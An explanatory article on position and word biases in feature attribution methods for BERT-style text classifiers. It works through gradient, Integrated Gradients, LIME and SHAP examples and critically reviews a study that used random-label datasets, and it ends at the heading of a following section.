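# Position and word biases in feature attribution for text models

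## What feature attribution is and what counts as a bias in it

Feature attribution is a family of techniques that explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring each part of the input. In text, the parts are words or fragments of words, and the scores are usually shown as a heat map, where a stronger colour behind a word means that the word is supposed to have contributed more to the output. People use these maps to check whether a classifier's output depends on sensible parts of the text and to find faults in training data. Researchers have found that the scores can be skewed towards certain positions in a text, such as its first or last words, or towards certain kinds of word, such as articles and punctuation marks. The skew may be an artefact of the technique, or it may accurately reflect a skew in the model itself, and the heat map looks the same in both cases.

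### How a model reads text

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word pieces or punctuation marks. It then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of typically several hundred numbers that represents the token inside the model. These embeddings don't record word order, so on their own they would make "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" look the same to the model. BERT, a widely used model that Google released in 2018, adds a second vector to each embedding, learned for that position in the sequence. A model of this kind can therefore come to depend on a word's position as well as on the word itself.

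The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with information from other tokens, using weights that the model computes separately for each text. BERT is an encoder model, so every token can attend to every other. A text classifier adds a small layer on top that turns the result into a probability for each class, such as 0.9 for "positive" when the input is a favorable film review.

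Attention weights give an incomplete picture of why a model produced its output, though people have often read them as explanations. Attention is only one of the routes by which a token can influence the output, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) pointed out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, cite eight studies for their statement that attention weights do not in general explain predictions faithfully. They suspect this is because the vector at each token already mixes in information from its neighbours, so a weight on the vector at "great" is not a weight on that word alone. Attribution methods avoid this particular problem by relating the output directly to the input tokens.

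### Five ways to score a token

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) treat a feature attribution for text as a function from *n* tokens to *n* numbers, where a high number means high importance. The definition is loose and probably has to be, because the meaning of importance varies between methods.

The simplest attribution method is the vanilla gradient. In a linear model, the size of an input's weight shows how much that input matters. Close to any particular input, a linear function approximates a deep network, and its weights are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its inputs. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the size of these derivatives to find the pixels that need to change least to change the class score most. A colour pixel has three derivatives,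 one per channel, and they kept the largest. A token has one derivative for each dimension of its embedding, so text tools also have to reduce them to one number, commonly the length of the gradient vector.

Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the embedding value and sums over the dimensions. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) show why the multiplication matters in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, using a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, *C* = 1.05·*x*₁ + 10·*x*₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, which makes the second investment look far more important. But if the person put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 to the final capital and the second only 10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the derivative alone a local attribution,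 because it describes the effect of tiny changes around the present input, and the product a global attribution, because it describes a contribution relative to an input of zero.

Both methods look at the gradient in a single spot, and this can go badly wrong. Take the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU(*z*) equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. It climbs from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and stays flat from there on. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give *x* a score of zero, although *x* is the only input there is and has moved the output all the way from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues used this example to motivate Integrated Gradients (IG), which averages the gradient along a straight path and multiplies by the distance travelled:

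$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here *F* is the model's output, *x* is the input and *x*′ is the baseline, an input that stands for "no information". As α runs from 0 to 1, the point where the gradient is taken moves from the baseline to the input. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives *x* the full score of 1.

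IG's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings because, they argue, training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. However, no real token has such an embedding, and the choice of baseline can shift scores between words. Software approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the true value, while a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check whether the scores add up to the total given by the completeness equation, and to add steps if they don't.

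LIME scores words without using gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, represent a text as a row of ones and zeros with an entry for each distinct word, where 1 means present and 0 means deleted. The procedure makes many copies of the text, deletes words at random from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the ones and zeros. Copies close to the original count for more, with weight exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original text and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. The fitted coefficients are the scores, and a cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short. In this original version, a word that occurs three times has only one entry, so LIME deletes all three occurrences together and gives them a single score.

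SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also works by taking parts of the input away, but it divides the credit by a rule from game theory, the Shapley value. Writing *N* for the set of all tokens and *f*(*S*) for the output when only the tokens in *S* are present, the score of token *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

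The Shapley value of token *i* is the average change in the output when token *i* is added, taken over every possible order of adding the tokens to an empty text. The scores of all the tokens plus the output for the empty text equal the output for the full text. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and it corresponds to completeness in IG. They also showed that LIME's usual weights do not yield Shapley values, so a LIME explanation need not add up in this way.

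The exact formula is slow to compute because it uses every subset of the tokens. Twenty tokens have about a million subsets, and each further token doubles the number. Partition SHAP arranges the tokens in a tree of groups and divides the credit down the tree, first between large groups and then within them. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the exact running time then grows only with the square of the number of inputs if the tree is balanced. Each group receives the credit it would have had as a single input. The result equals the ordinary Shapley values for a linear model, but for other models it can depend on how the software groups the tokens.

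### The same function, different scores

These methods can give very different results even on a very small function. Let *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁·*x*₂, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), so the output is 6.

The derivative with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂, which is 3, and the derivative with respect to *x*₂ is *x*₁, which is 2, so the vanilla gradient is (3, 2). Multiplying each derivative by its input gives (6, 6) for gradient × input. For IG, the path runs through the points (2α, 3α). The derivative with respect to *x*₁ along this path is 3α, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by *x*₁ = 2 gives 3. The derivative with respect to *x*₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying by *x*₂ = 3 also gives 3. The Shapley values are also 3 each, because adding the first input leaves the output at 0 and adding the second raises it to 6, and each input's contribution is averaged over both orders. If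 LIME gives equal weight to all four combinations of present and deleted inputs, it fits two slopes of 3 and an intercept of −1.5, so its linear model predicts 4.5 for an input whose true output is 6.

| Method | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 3 | 6 |
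| LIME, equal weights | 3 | 3 | 6, with an intercept of −1.5 |

The function is fully known, and every row is correct. A score of 3 under the vanilla gradient means that the output rises by 3 for each unit added to *x*₁. The score of 6 under gradient × input happens to equal the drop in output if *x*₁ fell to zero. The same is true of *x*₂, so it also scores 6. IG and Shapley values split the 6 equally between the two inputs. Recording only the top-1 attribution, the single highest-scored input, would give *x*₁ for the vanilla gradient and a tie for every other method.

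With a linear function and a zero baseline, gradient × input, IG and Shapley values all agree. Differences appear when inputs act jointly, as words do in a phrase like "not good". For example, Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at the input (1, 3), where IG gives *x*₁ all the credit and Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

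Completeness does not rule out a bias in where the scores fall either, because it constrains only their total. The scores (6, 0) and (0, 6) would also sum to 6. A method could give all the credit to the first token of every text and still satisfy the equation.

### Position bias and lexical bias

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, distinguish two kinds of bias, which they describe as the "where" and the "what" of an explanation. Attributions have a position bias if they systematically tend to fall on certain places in the input, and a lexical bias if they systematically tend to fall on certain words, word classes or punctuation marks.

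Both biases are systematic, so a single explanation can't reveal either one. If a comma gets the highest score in one review, the score may reflect something particular to that comma. Kamp and colleagues take the top-1 attribution for each text in a large test set, count how often it lands on each position and each type of token, and compare the counts with a reference distribution, which is the spread expected without bias. For random sequences of twenty tokens with nothing in them to learn, a sensible reference is an even spread, so in a thousand sequences each position should hold the top score about fifty times. Ordinary prose has no such simple reference. Reviewers may put their verdict in the last sentence, and "the" is far more common than "dreadful", so we should expect uneven counts even from a perfect method.

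A departure from the reference is still only a symptom. Suppose somebody knew for certain whether a classifier relies on a given token. Four situations would then be possible:

- A correct report: the model uses the token and the attribution shows it.
- A miss: the model uses the token and the attribution gives it little or nothing.
- A false alarm: the model ignores the token and the attribution scores it anyway.
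- A model preference: the model has itself learned to favour a position or a type of word, and the attributions reflect this from one text to the next.

Only misses and false alarms are errors of the method. When they regularly occur at the same positions or on the same words, they produce method bias, the part of a skew that comes from the attribution method rather than the model's computation. The model's own preference for certain positions or words can be just as skewed, and it may well be a reason to distrust the model, but a good attribution has to show it.

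The flat function above produces a miss: the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero even though *x* determined the output. False alarms are harder to identify. If a function does not depend on an input, its gradient with respect to that input is zero everywhere, and the vanilla gradient, gradient × input, IG and exact Shapley values all give that input exactly zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call this requirement Sensitivity(b). Transformer classifiers hardly ever have inputs like this, because attention connects every token to the output, so saying that a token has no effect can only mean that its effect is too small to matter. Shapley values also require running the model on mixtures of the input and the baseline. Some of these mixtures may resemble nothing in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that this could cause artefacts.

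The LIME paper contains a well-known example of model preference. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME's explanation for one of these messages highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. Word counts from the training data, which don't depend on LIME, make this explanation believable even though it looks wrong at first. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so a classifier that looks at single words would likely learn to rely on it.

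### Why a high score on "the" proves nothing by itself

Bias is most often suspected when a method gives high scores to function words, the grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Following Lyu and colleagues (2024), Kamp and colleagues argue that when a method ranks "the" above a content word like "great", which one would expect to be more informative, it is unclear whether the model relies on "the" or the method has failed to show the model's reliance on "great".

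Suppose an attribution method gives "The" the highest score in the sentence "The acting was great". The classifier may have relied on "great", in which case the score is wrong, and if this keeps happening it is a method bias. Or the classifier may have learned to rely on "The" because the positive reviews in its training set came from a magazine whose critics tend to open with an article. It may also have learned to give weight to whichever word comes first. These last two are model preferences, one for a word and one for a position. All three cases can produce the same heat map, so more heat maps from the same method would not distinguish them. That requires other evidence, such as how the output changes when the word is changed, or tests using training data built so that "the" carries no information about the class.

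Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish between artefacts of altering the input, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They therefore started from axioms, and they conclude that this approach rules out artefacts of the method. That conclusion seems too strong, because the axioms leave the choice of baseline open and two principled methods divide the credit differently for the min function.

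Kamp and colleagues take another approach, comparing methods applied to the same trained model. If the model were the only source of a skew, every method should show it. The methods disagree, so at least some of them must add a bias of their own. This inference is reasonable but needs some care because, as in the product example, methods that measure different things can disagree without either being wrong. Disagreement shows that the methods differ, but it isn't enough to determine which of them is wrong.

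### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. The newsgroup explanation was implausible and, as far as one can tell, faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a sensible-looking explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

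Asking people whether the highlighted words look right does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Showing that an explanation helps users make better decisions is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make good decisions by trusting the model when content words were highlighted, even though the highlights would not show which words the model had used. Similarly, a method with a lexical bias towards content words will look trustworthy for no good reason, and a method that highlights commas will look broken even when the commas mattered to the model.

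Jacovi and Goldberg also think searching for single counterexamples is unproductive, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will be wrong somewhere. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Heat maps at least make this possible, because they are claims about which tokens matter, and researchers can test those claims by erasing the tokens.

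The two most common tests of this sort are sufficiency and comprehensiveness, in the form that DeYoung and colleagues gave them. Let *m*(*x*)ⱼ be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class *j* for the text *x*, and let *r* be the highest-scored tokens. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Sufficiency is the drop in the predicted probability when only the top tokens, those the attribution ranks highest, are kept in the text. Comprehensiveness is the drop when only those tokens are removed. Say the model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. With the top tokens alone the probability is 0.85, and without them it is 0.30. Sufficiency is then 0.05 and comprehensiveness 0.60. A faithful attribution should have a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. Despite the name, a low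 sufficiency score means that the top tokens were enough to keep the prediction. A negative comprehensiveness score means that removing the top tokens raised the probability.

Both scores depend on how many tokens count as "top". DeYoung and colleagues either used the average number of tokens that human annotators had marked in the same dataset, or averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They also computed the scores for tokens in random order as a baseline. On film reviews, with a classifier built on BERT, average comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random order, so attention was the least faithful of the three methods by this measure. But attention agreed best with the words that people had marked, scoring 0.417 on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, compared with 0.385 for gradients, 0.280 for LIME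 and 0.259 for random order.

A weakness of sufficiency and comprehensiveness is that they are measured on texts with tokens removed. They also score the selected tokens as a group. If a method selects "great" and "the" but the model relies only on "great", removing both will still cause a large drop in the predicted probability. The pair then gets a high comprehensiveness score even though the method was wrong to select "the".

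## Experiments on models trained with random labels

Kamp and colleagues trained classifiers on texts with nothing to learn, so that an even spread would be a fair reference distribution. They built each text from a few tokens in random order and gave it a random class label. Neither a token's position nor its identity predicts the label, so a method that keeps giving its top score to the first token, or to commas, can't be reflecting a real regularity of the task.

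### Three datasets and sixty classifiers

Every text has twenty tokens, about the length of an average sentence. In the noun-det-period dataset, each position holds "table", "the" or a period. In period-comma, each position holds a period or a comma. Tokens in these two datasets can repeat or be absent from a text. In unique-punctuation, each text contains the same punctuation marks, once each, in a different order. Each dataset has 8,000 texts for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, with labels split evenly between two classes.

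Kamp and colleagues took two encoder models already trained on ordinary text, added a classification layer to each, and fine-tuned them by continuing the training on these texts. One was the base version of BERT, which has 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other was ModernBERT, which was released in 2024, has 149 million parameters and was trained on more varied text. BERT uses learned position vectors, while ModernBERT uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate the vectors inside the attention mechanism by an angle that depends on position, so that attention depends on the distance between two tokens. The researchers thought rotary embeddings might reduce position bias, and perhaps lexical bias as well. They expected that the more varied training text could either increase or decrease lexical bias.

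Each combination of model and dataset had ten runs with different random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights of the new layer, so the classifiers from these runs differ only by chance. All the classifiers performed at chance level, as intended, with F1 scores (a common measure of classification accuracy) between 0.33 and 0.55. Some may have put every text in the same class, which would give a score of about 0.33 if F1 is averaged over the two classes.

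The researchers then applied six methods to every classifier: Partition SHAP, LIME, the vanilla gradient, gradient × input and two versions of Integrated Gradients (IntGrad and IntGrad × I). For each test text, they kept only the top-1 attribution.

Before picking the top token, the researchers dropped the scores of two markers that the software places at the start and end of every text. This keeps the analysis on the twenty tokens of interest, but it also hides how much of the credit went to the markers. In BERT that share could be large, because in a widely used implementation, Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_bert*, the classifier's input comes from the vector at the first token, the start marker. The top token in these experiments may therefore have the highest score only because the markers, which received most of the credit, were excluded.

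Strings of periods and commas also look nothing like the prose that both models were first trained on. Kamp and colleagues answer that the training and test texts come from the same source, and that tokens as common as the period have ordinary embeddings. They argue that unfamiliar strings might even help, because the model can rely less on what it learned in its earlier training. This seems a fair defence of the design as a way to detect a skew, but it doesn't show how large the same skew would be on real sentences. They ran a separate experiment on sentences about causes and effects to find out.

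### Measuring a skew

Counting the top-1 attributions of the test texts gives two distributions for each classifier and method, one over the twenty positions and one over the types of token. All three measures in the study compare such distributions by their Jensen-Shannon distance. For two distributions *P* and *Q*, one first takes the average, *M*, and then works out how far each of the two lies from it:

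$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}}$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. (The upper limit of 1 holds for logarithms to base 2.)

Suppose a method gives 75% of its top scores to periods and 25% to commas in the period-comma data, and we compare this with an even split. The average of the two distributions is 62.5% periods and 37.5% commas. The sum for the method's distribution is 0.75·log₂(0.75/0.625) + 0.25·log₂(0.25/0.375) = 0.197 − 0.146 = 0.051. The sum for the even split is 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.625) + 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.375) = −0.161 + 0.208 = 0.047. Half of their total is 0.049, whose square root is 0.22.

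A preference of three to one produces a distance of only 0.22, so readers used to percentages may underrate such numbers. The scale also depends on the number of categories. A method that always picked the period would be 0.56 away from an even split between two token types, which is the maximum, while a method that always picked the first of twenty positions would reach 0.92. For twenty positions, a distance of 0.15 results if roughly 15% of the top scores fall on one position, instead of an even 5%, and the rest are spread equally over the other nineteen. A distance of 0.66 requires about 76% on one position. Two models can therefore be compared on the same dataset, but a lexical score of 0.3 and a position score of 0.3 do not describe equally strong preferences.

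The first measure, Bias-cons, concerns the consistency of the skew between seeds. Writing *P*⁽ʳ⁾ for the distribution from run *r*, it is the average distance over all pairs of runs for a given model *m* and method *a*:

$$\text{Bias-cons}_{m,a} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<s}\mathrm{JS}\big(P^{(r)}_{m,a},\,P^{(s)}_{m,a}\big)$$

With *R* = 10 runs there are 45 pairs. Despite the name, a high value means that the runs are inconsistent.

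Bias-agg pools the top-1 attributions of all ten runs into one distribution and measures its distance from the even distribution *U*:

$$\text{Bias-agg}_{m,a} = \mathrm{JS}\big(P_{m,a},\,U\big)$$

Bias-agg is the closest of the three to what people usually mean by bias, but a high value is evidence of a common tendency only if the runs also resemble one another. If ten runs each put all their top scores on a different position, they would share no preference, yet the pooled distribution would cover only half of the positions and have a Bias-agg of 0.56.

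Bias-attr leaves the even distribution out and compares each method with the other five on the same model:

$$\text{Bias-attr}_{m,a} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a'\neq a}\mathrm{JS}\big(P_{m,a},\,P_{m,a'}\big)$$

### Where the top scores fell

The table shows Bias-agg for the vanilla gradient and for LIME, along with the mean over all six methods.

| Dataset | Model | Position: vanilla gradient | Position: LIME | Position: mean of six | Lexical: vanilla gradient | Lexical: LIME | Lexical: mean of six |
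|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noun-det-period | BERT | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| noun-det-period | ModernBERT | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| period-comma | BERT | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| period-comma | ModernBERT | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| unique-punctuation | BERT | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| unique-punctuation | ModernBERT | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

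The vanilla gradient has the strongest position bias of the six methods in five of the six rows. The exception is ModernBERT on unique punctuation, where Partition SHAP has the strongest bias, at only 0.10. The highest value in the study is 0.66, for the vanilla gradient on ModernBERT with periods and commas, where the top scores cluster at the very start of the text. BERT's attributions on the same kind of data lean mostly towards the end, so the ModernBERT result does not generalise to BERT. Since every text has exactly twenty tokens, the experiment can't distinguish a bias towards high-numbered positions from a bias towards whatever comes just before the end marker.

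ModernBERT has lower position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons (three datasets times six methods), although the two models tie on average for periods and commas. BERT does at least as well as ModernBERT on lexical bias in 15 of 18. Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the two biases. The comparison covers only two models, and they differ in size, training text and handling of position, so it can't show which difference is responsible.

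Part of the trade-off between position and word bias may arise because the study counts only one token per text, so a strong bias of one kind limits how strong the other can be. If a method always picks the first token of a random sequence, that token is random, so the distribution over words is even. Likewise, a method that always picks the hash sign in the unique-punctuation data has an even distribution over positions, because the hash sign is equally likely to be anywhere. The vanilla gradient on ModernBERT shows this pattern, scoring 0.66 for position and 0.01 for words in one dataset, and 0.05 and 0.56 in another. Both biases can appear together if tokens repeat, since a method can prefer the earliest "the". In noun-det-period, the vanilla gradient on ModernBERT scores fairly high on both.

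The lexical results provide little evidence about why a particular word attracts high scores. "Table", "the" and the period differ in word class, frequency in ordinary text, embeddings and much else. The dataset has only one noun and one determiner, so an apparent preference for "the" could be a preference for determiners in general. The study also didn't vary word frequency by itself, for instance by making the same token rare in one training set and common in another, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim that attributions favour frequent words.

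The choice of seed considerably affected the results. Bias-cons for positions averaged 0.21 for ModernBERT and 0.26 for BERT. For words, it averaged 0.23 for ModernBERT and 0.19 for BERT. Periods and commas gave particularly inconsistent positions in both models. Two people who trained the same model on the same data with different seeds could therefore get visibly different skews from the same attribution method.

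To check that these differences are more than noise, Kamp and colleagues ran a randomisation test. They simulated ten models whose top scores fall at random over the twenty positions, computed Bias-cons for the ten, and repeated this a thousand times. In every combination of model, method and dataset, the real Bias-cons exceeded the simulated values with *p* < 0.05, and the effect sizes averaged 3.3, ranging from 1.4 to 7.6. With 1,000 test texts per run, sampling noise alone should produce a distance of about 0.08 between two unbiased runs, rather than the near-zero values they expect, but this is still far below the averages of 0.21 and 0.26.

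The test shows that the differences between seeds are not just noise and that individual runs have skews of their own. The researchers also take it to show a reproducible pattern across seeds, but this does not follow. Bias-cons is large when runs differ, so ten classifiers biased toward ten unrelated positions would pass the test easily. If all ten had the same strong bias toward the first token, their distributions would be nearly identical and the test might well fail. The evidence for a shared direction has to come from the pooled distributions, such as the concentration at the start of the text for ModernBERT.

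### Which row is Integrated Gradients?

Kamp and colleagues contrast the vanilla gradient with "the more elaborate" Integrated Gradients, which looks better balanced over positions on ModernBERT with periods and commas, though it somewhat favors periods. That comparison uses the row labelled IntGrad. The software suggests that the labels don't mean what a reader would naturally assume, which is that IntGrad is the standard method and IntGrad × I is a variant with an extra multiplication.

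The study used the six default methods of ferret, an open-source Python library for comparing attribution methods on transformers. ferret's code sets up Integrated Gradients twice, once with the option multiply_by_inputs off and once with it on, and its documentation offers the method as "plain gradients or multiplied by input token embeddings". Another library, Captum, does the calculation. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, switching the option on multiplies the result by the difference between the input and the baseline, which is the factor (*x* − *x*′) in the standard formula and is otherwise left out.

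IntGrad × I is Integrated Gradients as Sundararajan and colleagues defined it. IntGrad is only the average gradient along the path, which does not satisfy completeness. In Ancona and colleagues' terms, IntGrad is a local attribution and the full method is a global one. For the flat function in the previous section, IntGrad would give a score of one half and IntGrad × I the full score of 1.

The lexical Bias-agg of the two versions compares as follows.

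| Dataset | Model | IntGrad (average gradient) | IntGrad × I (standard IG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun-det-period | BERT | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| noun-det-period | ModernBERT | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| period-comma | BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| period-comma | ModernBERT | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| unique-punctuation | BERT | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| unique-punctuation | ModernBERT | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Standard IG has the higher lexical score in every row. Its position scores are also higher, for example on BERT, with 0.31 against 0.11 for periods and commas and 0.31 against 0.23 for unique punctuation. The good results for IntGrad therefore do not carry over to the method people usually call Integrated Gradients. On BERT with noun-det-period, standard IG even differed most from the other methods in its choice of words. This does not prove that standard IG is less faithful, since the multiplication by (*x* − *x*′) has a purpose, but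 the study can't be cited as evidence that IG is nearly free of bias.

IntGrad and the vanilla gradient also differ in how ferret treats signs. To get one score per token, ferret adds up that token's derivatives. For the vanilla gradient, it calls a Captum function that by default takes the absolute value of each derivative first. For IntGrad, the derivatives keep their signs, so positive and negative ones can cancel. The improvement between the two rows therefore can't be attributed entirely to IntGrad's averaging along a path.

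On BERT the cancellation should be complete. In the Hugging Face implementation, the sum of a token's word and position vectors goes straight into layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean from each entry and rescales the result. For example, (1, 2, 6) has a mean of 3, and adding 10 to every entry gives (11, 12, 16) with a mean of 13, so subtracting the mean leaves (−2, −1, 3) in both cases. Raising all entries of an embedding by the same amount therefore has no effect on anything BERT computes afterwards. The plain sum of the derivatives is the rate at which the output changes when all entries rise together, so it must be zero for every token at every point on the path.

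If that is right, the IntGrad scores for BERT contain only rounding errors, and the top-1 attribution is the token with the largest one. These errors may be spread unevenly over positions, so the study's IntGrad scores for BERT don't refute the argument. This explanation is a deduction from published code, and Kamp and colleagues may have run versions that behave differently. By default, ferret rescales the scores of each text so that their absolute values add up to one, which would make rounding errors look like ordinary attributions. Printing the raw scores would settle the matter, because they would all be tiny if they were only rounding errors. Until somebody checks, the BERT results for IntGrad are best left out of any ranking of methods. Standard IG doesn't have this problem, because it weights each derivative by a different amount before adding them up.

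### What a classifier at chance level still computes

With random labels, position and wording carry no information about the class, but the classifier may still use them. An attribution is supposed to explain the classifier.

A model trained on random labels could give class 1 a probability of 0.51 if a text begins with a period and 0.49 if it begins with a comma. Its accuracy on random labels would be 50%, but its output would depend only on the first token. A perfectly faithful attribution method would therefore give the first token the top score in all thousand test texts. Bias-agg would then be 0.92, close to its maximum, and all of it would be due to the model's preference.

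A real classifier can end up like this for several reasons. It starts from a model that already has tendencies from earlier training, and its new classification layer starts from random weights. The 8,000 random labels also contain coincidences. Across twenty positions, chance alone should produce at least one where class 1 is about two percentage points more common with a period than with a comma. The classifier can learn a coincidence of this size during training, and it will then apply it to the test texts even though it is useless there.

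The study's position scores count only the highest-scoring token in each text, which magnifies such small effects. Suppose the first token regularly receives 5.1% of the total score and each of the other nineteen slightly less than 5%. The heat map would look even to a reader, but the first token would rank highest every time. Deleting tokens from the unique-punctuation texts changed the predicted probabilities by at most 0.07 on average, which suggests that the real effects were small.

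The direction of an effect may matter too. By default, ferret explains class 1 for every text, and according to ferret's *Explaining*, a positive score means that the token contributed positively to the prediction. If periods make class 1 more likely in a classifier trained with one seed, methods with signed scores should give periods higher scores, while with another seed they may do the same for commas. Both sets of attributions would be correct, but the difference would appear as inconsistency between seeds. The vanilla gradient would not flip in this way because it ignores the direction of the effect.

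Kamp and colleagues state that Bias-agg "conflates both model bias and attribution method bias". They still conclude that the bias of the most deviant methods should come from the method and not from the model, because their settings controlled for position and wording. This goes too far, since those settings controlled the data and not the model. The model makes a large difference to position scores even on identical texts. With unique punctuation, the mean score over the six methods is 0.06 for ModernBERT and 0.30 for BERT.

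Swapping tokens one position at a time could separate the two sources in the period-comma data. The test would replace the first token of every test text with the other punctuation mark, measure how much the predicted probability changes, and repeat this for each of the other nineteen positions. If swaps at the start changed ModernBERT's output more than swaps elsewhere, the vanilla gradient's bias toward the start would at least partly reflect the model's behavior. If all twenty positions mattered about equally, that bias would be much harder to justify. The study reports results for deleting top-scored tokens, but does not compare positions in this way.

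### Disagreement, outliers and majorities

The study's strongest argument for method bias is that methods disagree on the same classifier. This argument doesn't depend on the even reference distribution, so the objection from chance-level models doesn't affect it. On the ten ModernBERT classifiers for periods and commas, the vanilla gradient has a position score of 0.66 and LIME has 0.07. The classifiers and texts are the same for both, so the difference must come from the methods.

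The vanilla gradient and LIME could both be right despite their different results. The output could be unusually sensitive to tiny changes in the first token's embedding even if deleting that token matters no more than deleting any other. But people usually read either heat map as showing which tokens mattered, and on that reading at least one of the two is misleading.

Kamp and colleagues ask whether the method that differs most from the others is usually the most biased. They appeal to the scientific principle that a finding is more likely to be correct if different means confirm it. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method with the highest position Bias-attr also had the highest position Bias-agg. For word bias, the same was true in four of the six combinations, and both exceptions were in the period-comma data. They found no clear pattern among the lowest scores, because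 several methods had similarly low ones.

Part of this match follows from the triangle inequality, which Jensen-Shannon distance obeys. If one method lies far from the even distribution and the others lie near it, the first must also lie far from the others. For ModernBERT with periods and commas, the vanilla gradient's distance from the even distribution is 0.66, and the other five methods average about 0.24. Its average distance from the other methods must therefore be at least 0.42, whatever causes the skew, and the observed value is 0.51. In this case, showing that the most biased method is also an outlier adds little to the finding that it is biased.

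The same results also show that a method can be far from the others without being more biased. LIME had the most even positions of the six methods and was the least biased by the study's own reference distribution. But it was also the second-furthest from the rest, with a Bias-attr of 0.31, while four of the others lay between 0.26 and 0.27.

The six methods are also not independent. Four use gradients of the same output with respect to the same embeddings, and two of those four differ only in the final multiplication. If gradients have a common weakness, most of the methods will share it. Agreement between a gradient method and a deletion method like LIME would be stronger evidence, but even these could agree on a wrong answer if, for example, both depended on how the model behaves on unnatural inputs.

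## Studies of classifiers trained on natural text

Ordinary text lacks the simple reference distribution that random strings of periods and commas provide. Researchers have either arranged the texts so that some of the unevenness cancels out, or compared how often each method selects words from each word class.

### Three sentences in six orders

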